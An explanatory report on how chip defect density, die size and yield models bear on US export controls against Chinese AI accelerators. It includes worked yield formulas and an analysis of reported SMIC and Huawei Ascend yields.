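# Can Engineering Around Poor Chip Yields Defeat Compute Export Controls?

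## Chip defects, AI accelerators and what the export controls deny

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the huge number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful accelerators out of China, and it has gradually extended its controls to the machines, memory and manufacturing services that Chinese firms would need to produce equivalents. These are denial-based controls, which work by withholding goods and services.

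Chinese companies have responded by making accelerators with the equipment they have. Huawei designs the most prominent line, called Ascend, and relies more and more on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). A foundry without the best equipment tends to make more defective chips. The share of its chips that it can sell is called the yield, and a low yield wastes silicon, machine time and money. Engineers can still get useful processors from a poor process by switching off the faulty parts of a chip, joining or stacking small working pieces of silicon, or building one enormous processor that routes data around its flaws. How far these techniques weaken the controls depends partly on how chips fail and partly on what counts as weakening them.

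### From wafer to package

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The foundry builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, its machines deposit a thin film, coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical, use light to project a pattern onto the coating (lithography), and etch away material where the pattern has gaps. An advanced chip has dozens of layers. The lowest form the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and the upper ones form the wires between them. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

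An accelerator's logic die does the arithmetic. Much of its area consists of cores, which are identical computing blocks repeated many times. The rest is shared circuitry, such as memory controllers and links to other chips, and a die has only one or a few of each.

The logic die needs data much faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. According to the research group Epoch AI, designers usually solve this by placing the die next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies, and mounting everything on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries only dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short wires move data quickly. The finished assembly is called a package. People use "chip" for both a single die and a whole package, which makes comparisons confusing. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, counts as one chip, although its package holds two large logic dies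 and eight stacks of HBM.

### Why the largest dies suffer most

The finest wires on a modern logic die are at most a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, so a particle far too small to see can leave a gap in a wire or a bridge of metal between two separate wires. Printing errors do similar damage. If one layer is slightly out of line with the layer below, a vertical connection may miss its wire. Most logic circuits have no spare parts, so a single break can corrupt every calculation that passes through it. The foundry cannot repair the break because it has by then built more layers on top.

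Die size matters because flaws fall across the wafer without regard to where one die ends and the next begins. Suppose that 40 fatal flaws land on a wafer. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for roughly 700 phone-sized dies of 100 mm² each, and 40 flaws can ruin at most 40 of them, or under 6 per cent. Now fill the same wafer with dies of 850 mm². Only about 80 fit, even if one ignores the waste around the curved edge, and the same 40 flaws could ruin half of them. (Some flaws will share a die, so the real losses are lower; the yield formulas deal with that.)

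AI accelerators fare badly in this comparison because their dies are large. Their cores exchange data constantly, and moving data within a die is faster and takes less energy than moving it between dies, so designers have good reason to fit as many cores as they can on each die. The lithography machine exposes one rectangular field at a time, measuring at most 26 by 33 mm, which limits a die to about 850 mm². Nvidia's dies are close to that limit. Huawei has recently moved to smaller ones. Epoch AI puts each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's top model of 2025, at about 665 mm², and each of the two in its successor, the Ascend 950, at about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since the newer chip depends much more heavily on SMIC.

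### What the controls withhold

The American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and cover four kinds of goods and services. Powerful finished accelerators have needed an export licence since October 2022 (BIS, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The same rules restricted advanced chipmaking tools, with a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned factories above certain technical thresholds. The Netherlands, home of the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, announced its own curbs in 2023 and later widened them, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. BIS added HBM and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment in December 2024 (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls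 to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). It tightened control of foundry services for Chinese accelerator designs in January 2025 (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025), and a further rule tightened these restrictions in November 2026.

Without the control on foundry services, a Chinese firm that cannot buy an Nvidia chip, or the tools to make one, could get around the other controls by designing its own chip and paying TSMC to manufacture it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved status is a restricted data-centre chip, unless it can establish otherwise. The rule also covers firms that assemble packages. Huawei had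 already obtained some TSMC dies before the rule came in. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. It reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025, and it expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Once it does, SMIC's own yields will matter much more.

Finished accelerators are the least settled item on the list. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened the way for case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older model. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the main obstacle was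 no longer Washington but Beijing, which had restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. A shortage of accelerators in China is therefore no longer clear evidence that US export controls work, because Chinese policy causes some of it.

### How denying tools is meant to hurt

The case for withholding EUV machines starts with the fact that shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that Chinese foundries use work at 193 nanometres. An EUV machine can therefore print in one exposure some patterns that are too fine for a single DUV exposure. A foundry with only DUV has to split such a pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn, for example by printing every second line and then the lines in between.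 This is called multipatterning.

Every extra pass adds coating, exposure, etching and cleaning, and so more chances for a particle to land on the wafer. The passes must also line up with one another to within a few nanometres. If each of a hundred extra steps spoiled just one die in a thousand, together they would ruin almost a tenth of the dies. Extra passes also slow production, because a machine that must expose the same layer three or four times finishes fewer wafers a day. Each good die then costs more to make, since each wafer is more expensive to process and yields fewer good dies. Epoch AI similarly argues that SMIC could push DUV further only with lower throughput, higher costs and more process risk.

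The argument is sound, but it shows only that good yields are harder to reach without EUV, not that they are impossible. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which entered volume production in 2018, used only DUV and was a commercial success. ("7 nm" is a label for a generation of technology and no longer measures any particular feature.) A foundry that lacks EUV can therefore reach good yields at that level if it has enough experience and good enough supporting tools. This helps explain why the December 2024 rules went well beyond lithography to cover equipment for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the rules also covered tools for making HBM and for advanced packaging.

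The penalty grows past 7 nm, and the evidence there favours the controls. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, another CSIS analysis, is otherwise sceptical of the controls but accepts that tool restrictions have effectively limited China's ability to produce chips beyond 7 nm in the near term. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) reports that China's 7 nm chips are slower, less power-efficient and more expensive to produce than 5 nm and 3 nm chips.

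Part of that gap comes from lower transistor density rather than defects. Epoch AI puts the density of N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Even a defect-free SMIC die would hold about half as many transistors as a TSMC die of the same size. Huawei could make up the difference by using twice as much silicon per processor, but that would take more wafers and expose more of each processor's area to defects.

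It is unclear how long the denial will last. China still buys many DUV machines. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the EUV machines, expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales, as Zhang reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would cut those sales further. ASML's finance chief argues that it would only speed up Chinese substitutes, though ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The sceptical CSIS analysis partly supports ASML's argument. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the home market from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, although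 CSIS thinks the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older generations of chip. Chinese scientists have also reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of older ASML models. The prototype is still far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a week, and Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography machines to produce results until after 2030.

### Four meanings of "defeating" the controls

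In its 2024 announcement, BIS gave the aims of its rules as "slowing" China's development of advanced AI and "impairing" the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry that can do without foreign suppliers. It has never claimed that the rules would make Chinese accelerators impossible. Whether engineering around poor yields defeats the controls is four separate questions, and the answers may differ.

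The least demanding question is whether China can make usable accelerators at all. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, but many of the parts were foreign, so the answer is not a clear yes. The harder question is whether SMIC's logic dies and Chinese memory can support large-scale production on their own.

Parity per chip means a Chinese package that performs as well as Nvidia's best. The Ascend 950 reaches 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion calculations a second) in a low-precision number format that AI models often use, while Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5. Among the techniques for rescuing yield, switching off faulty cores saves a die but leaves it slower, while joining several dies in one package makes the package faster.

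A poor yield shows most directly in cost. If 30 per cent of the dies on a wafer work and a rival gets 90 per cent, each good die carries three times as much of the wafer's cost. The prices buyers see also include profit margins and subsidies. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips are level on memory bandwidth per dollar. Electricity adds to the cost of using the chips, and DW points out that China's plentiful power makes inefficient chips less of a handicap than they would be elsewhere.

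Total computing power is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. CSIS counts at least nine Chinese firms with more than 10,000 AI chips shipped or ordered, but those other than Huawei are too small to change the comparison much.

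A government that cared enough about total computing power could accept weak chips and high costs, pay for the extra wafers and link more processors together. Huawei already links more processors. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack joins 72. But extra wafers help only if logic dies are limiting production, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will run short of HBM first.

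## How defect density and die size determine yield

The wafer with 40 fatal flaws holds about 60 whole 850 mm² dies, allowing for its curved edge. The flaws would ruin 40 of them only if each hit a different die. Each die covers about 1.2 per cent of the wafer, so a flaw has a 98.8 per cent chance of missing any given die. If the flaws land independently, the chance that all 40 miss it is 0.988⁴⁰, or about 62 per cent. The foundry should therefore expect to lose about 38 per cent of its dies, or 23 of the 60.

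The same reasoning gives a general formula. Engineers describe the dirtiness of a process by its defect density, D, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. A wafer of area W carries D × W flaws on average, and a die of area A escapes them all with probability (1 − A/W)^(DW). When the wafer is much larger than the die, this comes very close to

Y = exp(−AD)

where Y is the yield and exp(−AD) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −AD. This is the Poisson model. The product AD is the average number of flaws per die. At an average of one flaw per die, 37 per cent of dies still have none, because others have two or three.

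Under this formula, doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a process that yields 60 per cent at 400 mm² yields 36 per cent at 800 mm². Leachman (2014) points out in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, that flaws from different manufacturing steps add up, so the yields of the steps multiply. If the extra passes of multipatterning add 0.05 flaws per cm², a 400 mm² die keeps 82 per cent of the yield it would otherwise have had, but an 814 mm² die keeps only 67 per cent.

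D counts only flaws that make a die fail, so it excludes a particle that lands harmlessly in an empty stretch between wires. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008), a lecture on process control, calls the region where a flaw of a given size would cause a failure the "critical area". Flaws about as wide as the finest wires cause most failures, since smaller ones seldom bridge a gap and much larger ones are rare. D therefore depends on the chip's design as well as on the factory, and a foundry may have several values of D for one process. TSMC has reported separate figures for phone chips and for large high-performance dies, according to WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*.

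### Why clustering raises yield

Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies of up to about 25 mm², or where the average number of defects per die (die area times defect density, or AD) is below one. Accelerator dies are many times larger, and on a poor process they average more than one defect each. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev report in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* that engineers had noticed by 1964 that the Poisson formula was "badly pessimistic" about large chips.

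Manufacturing flaws cluster. A scratch or a splash of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, puts many flaws in one place, and some wafers come out of a machine dirtier than others. A flaw on a die that is already ruined does no further harm, so for a given number of flaws, yield is higher when they are clustered.

Yield is higher when flaws cluster than when the same number are spread evenly. If a wafer averages one flaw per die and the flaws fall evenly at random, 37 per cent of dies survive. If half the wafer instead averages 0.2 flaws per die and the other half 1.8, the overall average is still one, but 82 per cent of dies survive in the first half and 17 per cent in the second, or 49 per cent overall.

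The better formulas repeat this calculation for a whole range of defect densities. They apply the Poisson formula at each density and average the results according to how common each density is. They differ only in the spread they start from. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs proposed a triangular spread in 1964, in which densities run from zero to twice the average and cluster around the middle. It gives

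Y = ((1 − exp(−AD)) / (AD))²

R. B. Seeds used an exponential spread in 1967, in which very clean areas are the most common and a few areas are filthy. The result is simpler and much more optimistic:

Y = 1 / (1 + AD)

Okabe, Nagata and Shimada in 1972, and Stapper in 1973, used a gamma distribution, whose shape an engineer can adjust to fit the data. This leads to the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

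The cluster parameter α measures how evenly the flaws are spread, with a low α meaning heavy clustering. The formula matches Seeds's model at α = 1, comes close to Murphy's at α = 5, and approaches Poisson's as α grows further. A foundry can calculate α from its own flaw counts on many dies as μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ is the mean count per die and σ² is the variance, a measure of how far the counts scatter. Outsiders don't have the counts, so they have to assume a value.

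Published values of the clustering parameter α vary widely. MIT OpenCourseWare gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memories and microprocessors, while Bogdanov and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 7. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses 2 to 5 for a 28 nm process. Bogdanov and colleagues say the Poisson formula can be used when α is above 4 or 5, but it is inaccurate for large dies on processes with high defect density. For a 665 mm² die at D = 0.5 defects per cm², the negative binomial formula with α = 5 gives a yield of 7.8 per cent, more than double the Poisson figure.

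The negative binomial model also has a weakness at these die sizes. In its usual form it assumes that defect clusters are larger than dies, so that each die is in either a clean area or a dirty one. Bogdanov and colleagues note that chips of around a square inch may well be larger than the clusters, and a 665 mm² die is just over a square inch. A die that spans several clusters covers both clean and dirty areas, and so loses part of the yield benefit of clustering. With α = 2, the standard formula gives a 665 mm² die a yield of 14 per cent at D = 0.5. If the die straddles two independent areas, each with α = 2, the yield falls to 8.9 per cent. A value of α measured on small chips is therefore likely to overstate the yield of large ones.

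### Three die sizes at three defect densities

The table applies all four formulas to dies of 400 mm² (a logic die in Huawei's Ascend 950), 665 mm² (a logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910C) and 814 mm² (the die in Nvidia's H100).

The defect densities range from very good to mediocre. In *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm*, an article on the hardware site AnandTech, Cutress (2020) wrote that a density below 0.5 per cm² is usually good. He reported that TSMC's 5 nm process was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, just before its main production ramp. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model from Tsinghua University, assumed 0.13 for early 7 nm production.

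| Die area | D (per cm²) | Flaws per die (AD) | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 0.1 | 0.40 | 67% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| 400 mm² | 0.25 | 1.00 | 37% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| 400 mm² | 0.5 | 2.00 | 14% | 19% | 25% | 33% |
| 665 mm² | 0.1 | 0.67 | 51% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 665 mm² | 0.25 | 1.66 | 19% | 24% | 30% | 38% |
| 665 mm² | 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 14% | 23% |
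| 814 mm² | 0.1 | 0.81 | 44% | 47% | 51% | 55% |
| 814 mm² | 0.25 | 2.04 | 13% | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 814 mm² | 0.5 | 4.07 | 1.7% | 5.8% | 11% | 20% |

These yields include only defect-free dies. A company that switches off faulty cores and sells the chips anyway will get a higher yield, sometimes much higher.

The choice of formula matters little when defect density is low. For a 665 mm² die at D = 0.1, the four formulas give yields between 51 and 60 per cent, but at D = 0.5 they give 3.6 to 23 per cent. This makes the export controls hard to judge from outside, because the formulas give similar yields for TSMC but very different ones for a struggling foundry. At the higher defect density, the Poisson figure is probably too low because defects cluster, while the Seeds figure would apply only with very heavy clustering. The two middle columns are a more sensible range, though nobody can narrow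 it much further without the foundry's own data.

### Counting the dies on a wafer

A yield is a share, and a buyer needs a number of chips. The common estimate of how many whole dies fit on a wafer, which Du and colleagues also use, is

N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of the die. The second is a correction for the dies that the round edge cuts off: it divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 665 mm² die the first term is 106 and the second 26, which leaves about 80 candidates. The formula gives 143 candidates at 400 mm² and 63 at 814 mm². Real counts differ by a few, because dies are seldom exactly square and the saw needs a gap between them.

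A larger die reduces the number of good dies per wafer because fewer fit and a smaller share of them work. An 814 mm² die has about twice the area of a 400 mm² die, and fewer than half as many fit on a wafer. Under the negative binomial model, at D = 0.5 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 36 good dies at 400 mm² and 7 at 814 mm². At D = 0.1, it gives about 99 and 32.

### Working back from a published yield

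Foundries rarely publish D, so analysts calculate it from yield and die area. The Poisson model gives D = −ln(Y)/A, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the negative binomial model gives D = (α/A) × (Y^(−1/α) − 1). Murphy's formula has no simple inverse, so analysts have to find D by trial and error.

Suppose a newspaper reports that 30 per cent of a company's 665 mm² dies work. The Poisson formula turns this into a D of 0.18. Murphy's gives 0.20, the negative binomial with α = 2 gives 0.25, and Seeds's gives 0.35. So a quoted defect density means little unless the formula behind it comes with it. (Some engineers use a further variant, the Bose-Einstein model, which multiplies together a Seeds yield for each of the hardest layers. Its D counts flaws per layer, and one cannot put it into the other formulas at all.)

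The disagreement mostly cancels out if the analyst sticks to one formula and stays near the original die size. For a 400 mm² die, each of the four densities gives a yield of between 42 and 48 per cent in its own formula. Pairing a density with another model's formula produces larger errors. The Poisson density gives 58 per cent in Seeds's formula, and the Seeds density gives 25 per cent in the Poisson formula.

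Estimating a large die's yield from a small die's is risky, even with the same formula for both, because the formulas give very different results. If a 100 mm² phone chip yields 60 per cent, the same process should yield 3.3 per cent at 665 mm² under the Poisson model, 7.5 per cent under Murphy, 12 per cent under the negative binomial and 18 per cent under Seeds. A good yield on phone chips is therefore weak evidence of a good yield on accelerators.

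A headline yield can mislead if it omits the die size. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* uses a defect density of 1.271 per cm², which it converts into a yield of 32 per cent for a 100 mm² phone processor. Murphy's formula reproduces that conversion and implies that a chip yielding 80 per cent at this density measures only about 18 mm². By the same formula, a 665 mm² die made on that process at that time would have yielded 1.4 per cent.

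D and α are both uncertain, so yield is better given as a range than as a single figure. Du and colleagues repeatedly draw both values at random from plausible ranges for each process, then report the probability of getting at least a given number of working chips. Outside analysts could estimate a Chinese foundry's output the same way, though they would have to use wide ranges.

### Losses that the formulas leave out

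Everything so far concerns random defects, which can land anywhere. Two other kinds of loss follow different rules.

A systematic defect comes from the design or the process and recurs in the same place. A particular arrangement of wires may print badly on every die, or a film may come out too thin around the rim of every wafer. Edge loss of this kind was the main systematic problem at all five chipmakers that Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed in 2002 and 2003. In parametric loss, all the circuits work, but the die is too slow or draws too much power, often because its wires or transistors came out slightly the wrong width. The designer can reduce this loss by lowering the target speed, which lets more dies pass.

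The formulas cannot describe systematic or parametric losses, because they assume that each extra square millimetre adds the same risk. If one wiring pattern fails on every die, halving the die does not help as long as both halves contain the pattern. The usual remedy is to multiply the random yield by a separate factor for each kind of loss. A process with a random yield of 30 per cent, a systematic factor of 85 per cent and a parametric factor of 90 per cent has an overall yield of 23 per cent. An analyst who saw only the 23 per cent and applied the Poisson formula to a 665 mm² die would calculate a defect density of 0.22 per cm², when the true figure is 0.18.

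A foundry can separate the area-dependent losses from the rest with its own test results, using a method Leachman describes. It starts with a map of the dies that passed and failed. It treats each pair of neighbours as a single die of twice the area, which passes only if both halves do, then repeats this with groups of three, four and so on. Random losses grow with the area of the group, while the systematic factor stays the same. On a graph of the logarithm of yield against area, the points should lie near a straight line. Its slope gives D, and its value at zero area gives the systematic factor. The separation is imperfect because edge losses also grow with die size, so the method partly counts them as random losses.

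Using a related method, Leachman split the losses on 11 products from the surveyed companies, made on processes from 350 nm to 130 nm, and found that systematic losses were larger than random ones in eight of them. His method counts sudden bursts of contamination as systematic, which raises the systematic share, and the processes are now very old. The survey also found that all but one of the companies had begun to run every critical layer of a wafer through the same lithography machine. This slowed the factory down, but yields rose enough to make up for it, largely because fewer chips failed for reasons unrelated to particles. Multipatterning splits each fine layer into several exposures, so a foundry that uses it has more exposures to match in this way and can lose more yield to small differences between machines.

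Yield in the ordinary sense also covers only the die. Feng and Ma multiply die yield by the share of wafers that survive processing, the packaging yield and the share that passes final testing. This formula holds only for a package with one die.

### How defect density falls with practice

Defect density is highest when a process is new and falls as engineers trace the causes of failure. They inspect sample wafers between steps, compare the flaws they see with the dies that later fail, and cut open bad chips to find the fault. This work depends on the kind of inspection equipment that American export rules restrict.

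Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes an April 2025 TSMC slide in which each generation's defect density drops sharply around the start of mass production. The 5 nm family improved fastest early on, and the 7 nm family more gradually. AnandTech suggests that wider use of EUV may explain part of the 5 nm advantage, which fits the case for the controls, although TSMC had also learned a good deal by then. TSMC names production volume and product variety as the main drivers of improvement. A foundry that makes few advanced wafers for a handful of customers would therefore be at a disadvantage even with equally good machines.

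Chipmakers reduce yield losses at very different rates. Among those in Leachman's survey, losses on the 180 nm generation shrank by an average of 6.5 per cent a month, with the best performer at 12 per cent and the worst at 2.1 per cent. At those rates, the best would halve its losses in about five months and the worst would need almost three years. Improvement also slows over time. WikiChip reports that TSMC's 7 nm defect density fell faster than that of any earlier generation, then levelled off at about the same value as its predecessors.

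Large dies gain proportionally the most from this learning. If a foundry cuts D from 0.5 to 0.25, the negative binomial yield rises from 25 to 44 per cent for a 400 mm² die and from 11 to 25 per cent for an 814 mm² die. A yield figure for a large accelerator die can therefore be out of date within a year.

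## Reported yields at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry

SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips without EUV. It has used the second generation of the process, N+2, for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and in late 2025 Huawei moved its flagship phones to the third, N+3. Journalists, bank analysts and unnamed industry sources have reported yields from 15 to 70 per cent for these processes. Much of the spread arises because they counted different chips or defined a working chip differently.

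### How multipatterning adds defects

A DUV machine can print parallel lines in a single exposure at a pitch of about 80 nm, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The densest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need half that pitch or less. Two interleaved exposures can halve the pitch, but the second set of lines has to land exactly midway between the lines of the first. For the finest layers, foundries usually avoid that problem with self-aligned double patterning.

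The foundry first prints a row of temporary ridges and coats the surface with a thin film. It then etches straight down, which removes the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them but leaves it on their sides. Removing the ridges leaves two thin walls where each one stood, so ridges 80 nm apart become lines 40 nm apart. To make finer lines, the foundry treats the thin walls as new ridges and repeats the coating, etching and stripping. This process, called self-aligned quadruple patterning, turns every original ridge into four lines.

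Each round adds the usual risk of defects from particles, and a break in one ridge becomes a break in two or four lines. Small errors in ridge width also carry over. Suppose the ridges are spaced 80 nm center to center, and each should be 20 nm wide with 20 nm of film on either side. Every gap between the finished walls should then be 20 nm. If the ridges come out 2 nm too wide, the gaps where they stood measure 22 nm and the gaps between them 18 nm. A second round copies that unevenness and adds its own. Where the foundry turns the gaps into wires, some wires are then thinner than others and carry signals more slowly, so a die can be too slow even if nothing in it is broken.

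Alignment errors become a problem again at the end of the ridge method. The method makes only long, continuous lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop and start, so the foundry has to make further exposures to cut the lines. Each cut must hit the right line and miss its neighbours. EUV exposures also need aligning, but each layer takes fewer of them.

### What a teardown of N+3 found

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how much of this SMIC has taken on. They sliced through a Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3, and compared it with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6. N6 is also a 7 nm-class process, but it uses some EUV.

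N+3 was slightly denser than TSMC's N6, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million, but SMIC needed much harder patterning to get there. The Kirin's lowest layer of wires has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is too fine for double patterning, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning. N6's fine wires have a pitch of about 40 nm, for which double patterning is enough. The Kirin's lowest wires also alternated in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of unevenness the ridge method produces. Its transistors stand on strips of silicon 9.5 times as high as they are wide, against 7.8 for TSMC's, and taller, thinner strips are more fragile.

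Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC's density comes with more masks, greater sensitivity to misalignment and higher cost. The comparison does not isolate the effect of EUV, because TSMC also has far more experience and a free choice of other tools. It cannot be used to estimate yield, because only working chips end up in phones on sale. It does suggest that the next step will be harder, because the layer that carries wires between neighbouring circuits is already at the limit of double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner expect a denser N+4 to require quadruple patterning there too.

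### What the published figures count

The highest estimate from a named analyst comes from Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen. In 2025 he put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 60 to 70 per cent, up from under 40 per cent at launch in late 2023, according to LaPedus in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. Sankar was working out how many phones Huawei could ship, so his estimate is presumably for phone chips of around 140 mm².

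Reported yields for Huawei's Ascend dies, which measure 665 mm², are lower. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite press reports from September 2024 that put yields at 20 per cent for the Ascend 910C and 50 per cent for the older 910B. In February 2025 the Financial Times, relying on industry sources, put the 910C at nearly 40 per cent, enough to make the Ascend line profitable for the first time. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent, which would match industry norms. Tsai and Li do not say whether these yields include dies with some cores switched off.

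A month later, CSIS reported a yield of 20 per cent in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, counting only dies with no defects that affect performance. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the roughly 80 dies on a wafer meet that standard. Some of the others work with degraded performance and some do not work at all, in unknown proportions. The industry forum SemiWiki reproduces the passage.

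In May 2025 Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities estimated a yield of about 30 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of SMIC's revenue from Huawei's AI chips by more than half because of poor yields, according to a headline in Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster*.

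Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20 per cent for the largest dies that SMIC makes on N+2 for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that the failures include dies that miss their speed or voltage targets as well as dies with defects, and that Cambricon might still sell some of them as lesser products. Bloomberg's figure is the closest thing to independent support for the 20 per cent that CSIS gave for Huawei, but both figures concern the same foundry and may rely on some of the same sources.

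Some of the disagreement over Ascend may come from packaging. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two of the same type, so if the September 2024 figures of 20 and 50 per cent were die yields, they could not both be right. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS's industry sources put the share of 910Cs that survive packaging at about 75 per cent. If half of all dies work and they are paired without testing, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 19 per cent, of the packages should work, which is close to the reported 20 per cent. Huawei would have had good reason to test the dies first, but an analyst could easily have made the estimate this way. Similarly, Mizuho's 30 per cent equals the Financial Times's 40 per cent after a quarter of the chips are lost in packaging. Both matches could be coincidence.

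The remaining estimates, a month apart, are 40 per cent from the Financial Times and 20 per cent from CSIS. They could both be true if a fifth of the dies are perfect and another fifth work with some cores switched off. But CSIS reports that Huawei's customers have shown little demand for degraded chips, which casts doubt on this explanation. CSIS's source may also have been passing on an older number.

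### From yields to defect densities

The table converts the reported yields into defect densities using the Poisson model and the negative binomial model with α = 2, both from the previous section. The assumed die areas are 665 mm² for Ascend dies and 137 mm² for phone chips, the size Epoch AI gives for Huawei's Kirin 9020. The table omits Cambricon because its reported yield came without a die size.

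| Reported by | Date | Chip | Yield | D, Poisson | D, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPedus, from TD Cowen | 2025 | Phone chips | 60–70% | 0.26–0.37 | 0.29–0.42 |
| Tsai and Li, from press reports | September 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Tsai and Li, from press reports | September 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Tsai and Li, from the Financial Times | February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
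| CSIS | March 2025 | Ascend 910B die | 20% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| TechNode, from Mizuho | May 2025 | Ascend 910C | About 30% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

These densities are correct only if every die counted in the yield is perfect and random defects cause every loss. If a reported yield includes partly disabled dies, the true density is higher. If half of the dies in the 40 per cent yield reported by the Financial Times had cores switched off, the density would be 0.24, not 0.14. Losses from slow dies or badly printed patterns make the calculated density too high.

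A density of 0.14 would make SMIC's process about as clean as TSMC's early 7 nm, for which Feng and Ma assumed 0.13. TSMC did that without EUV, so the figure is possible. But SMIC would have had to match TSMC's early performance while export controls restricted many of its other tools. Huawei's 60 per cent target is harder to accept as a yield of perfect dies. A 665 mm² die would need a density of 0.08 to reach it, lower than TSMC's 5 nm process had just before its main production ramp. Few people would call that an industry norm unless they were speaking loosely about chips in general. The Financial Times's sources were more likely counting every die that Huawei could sell.

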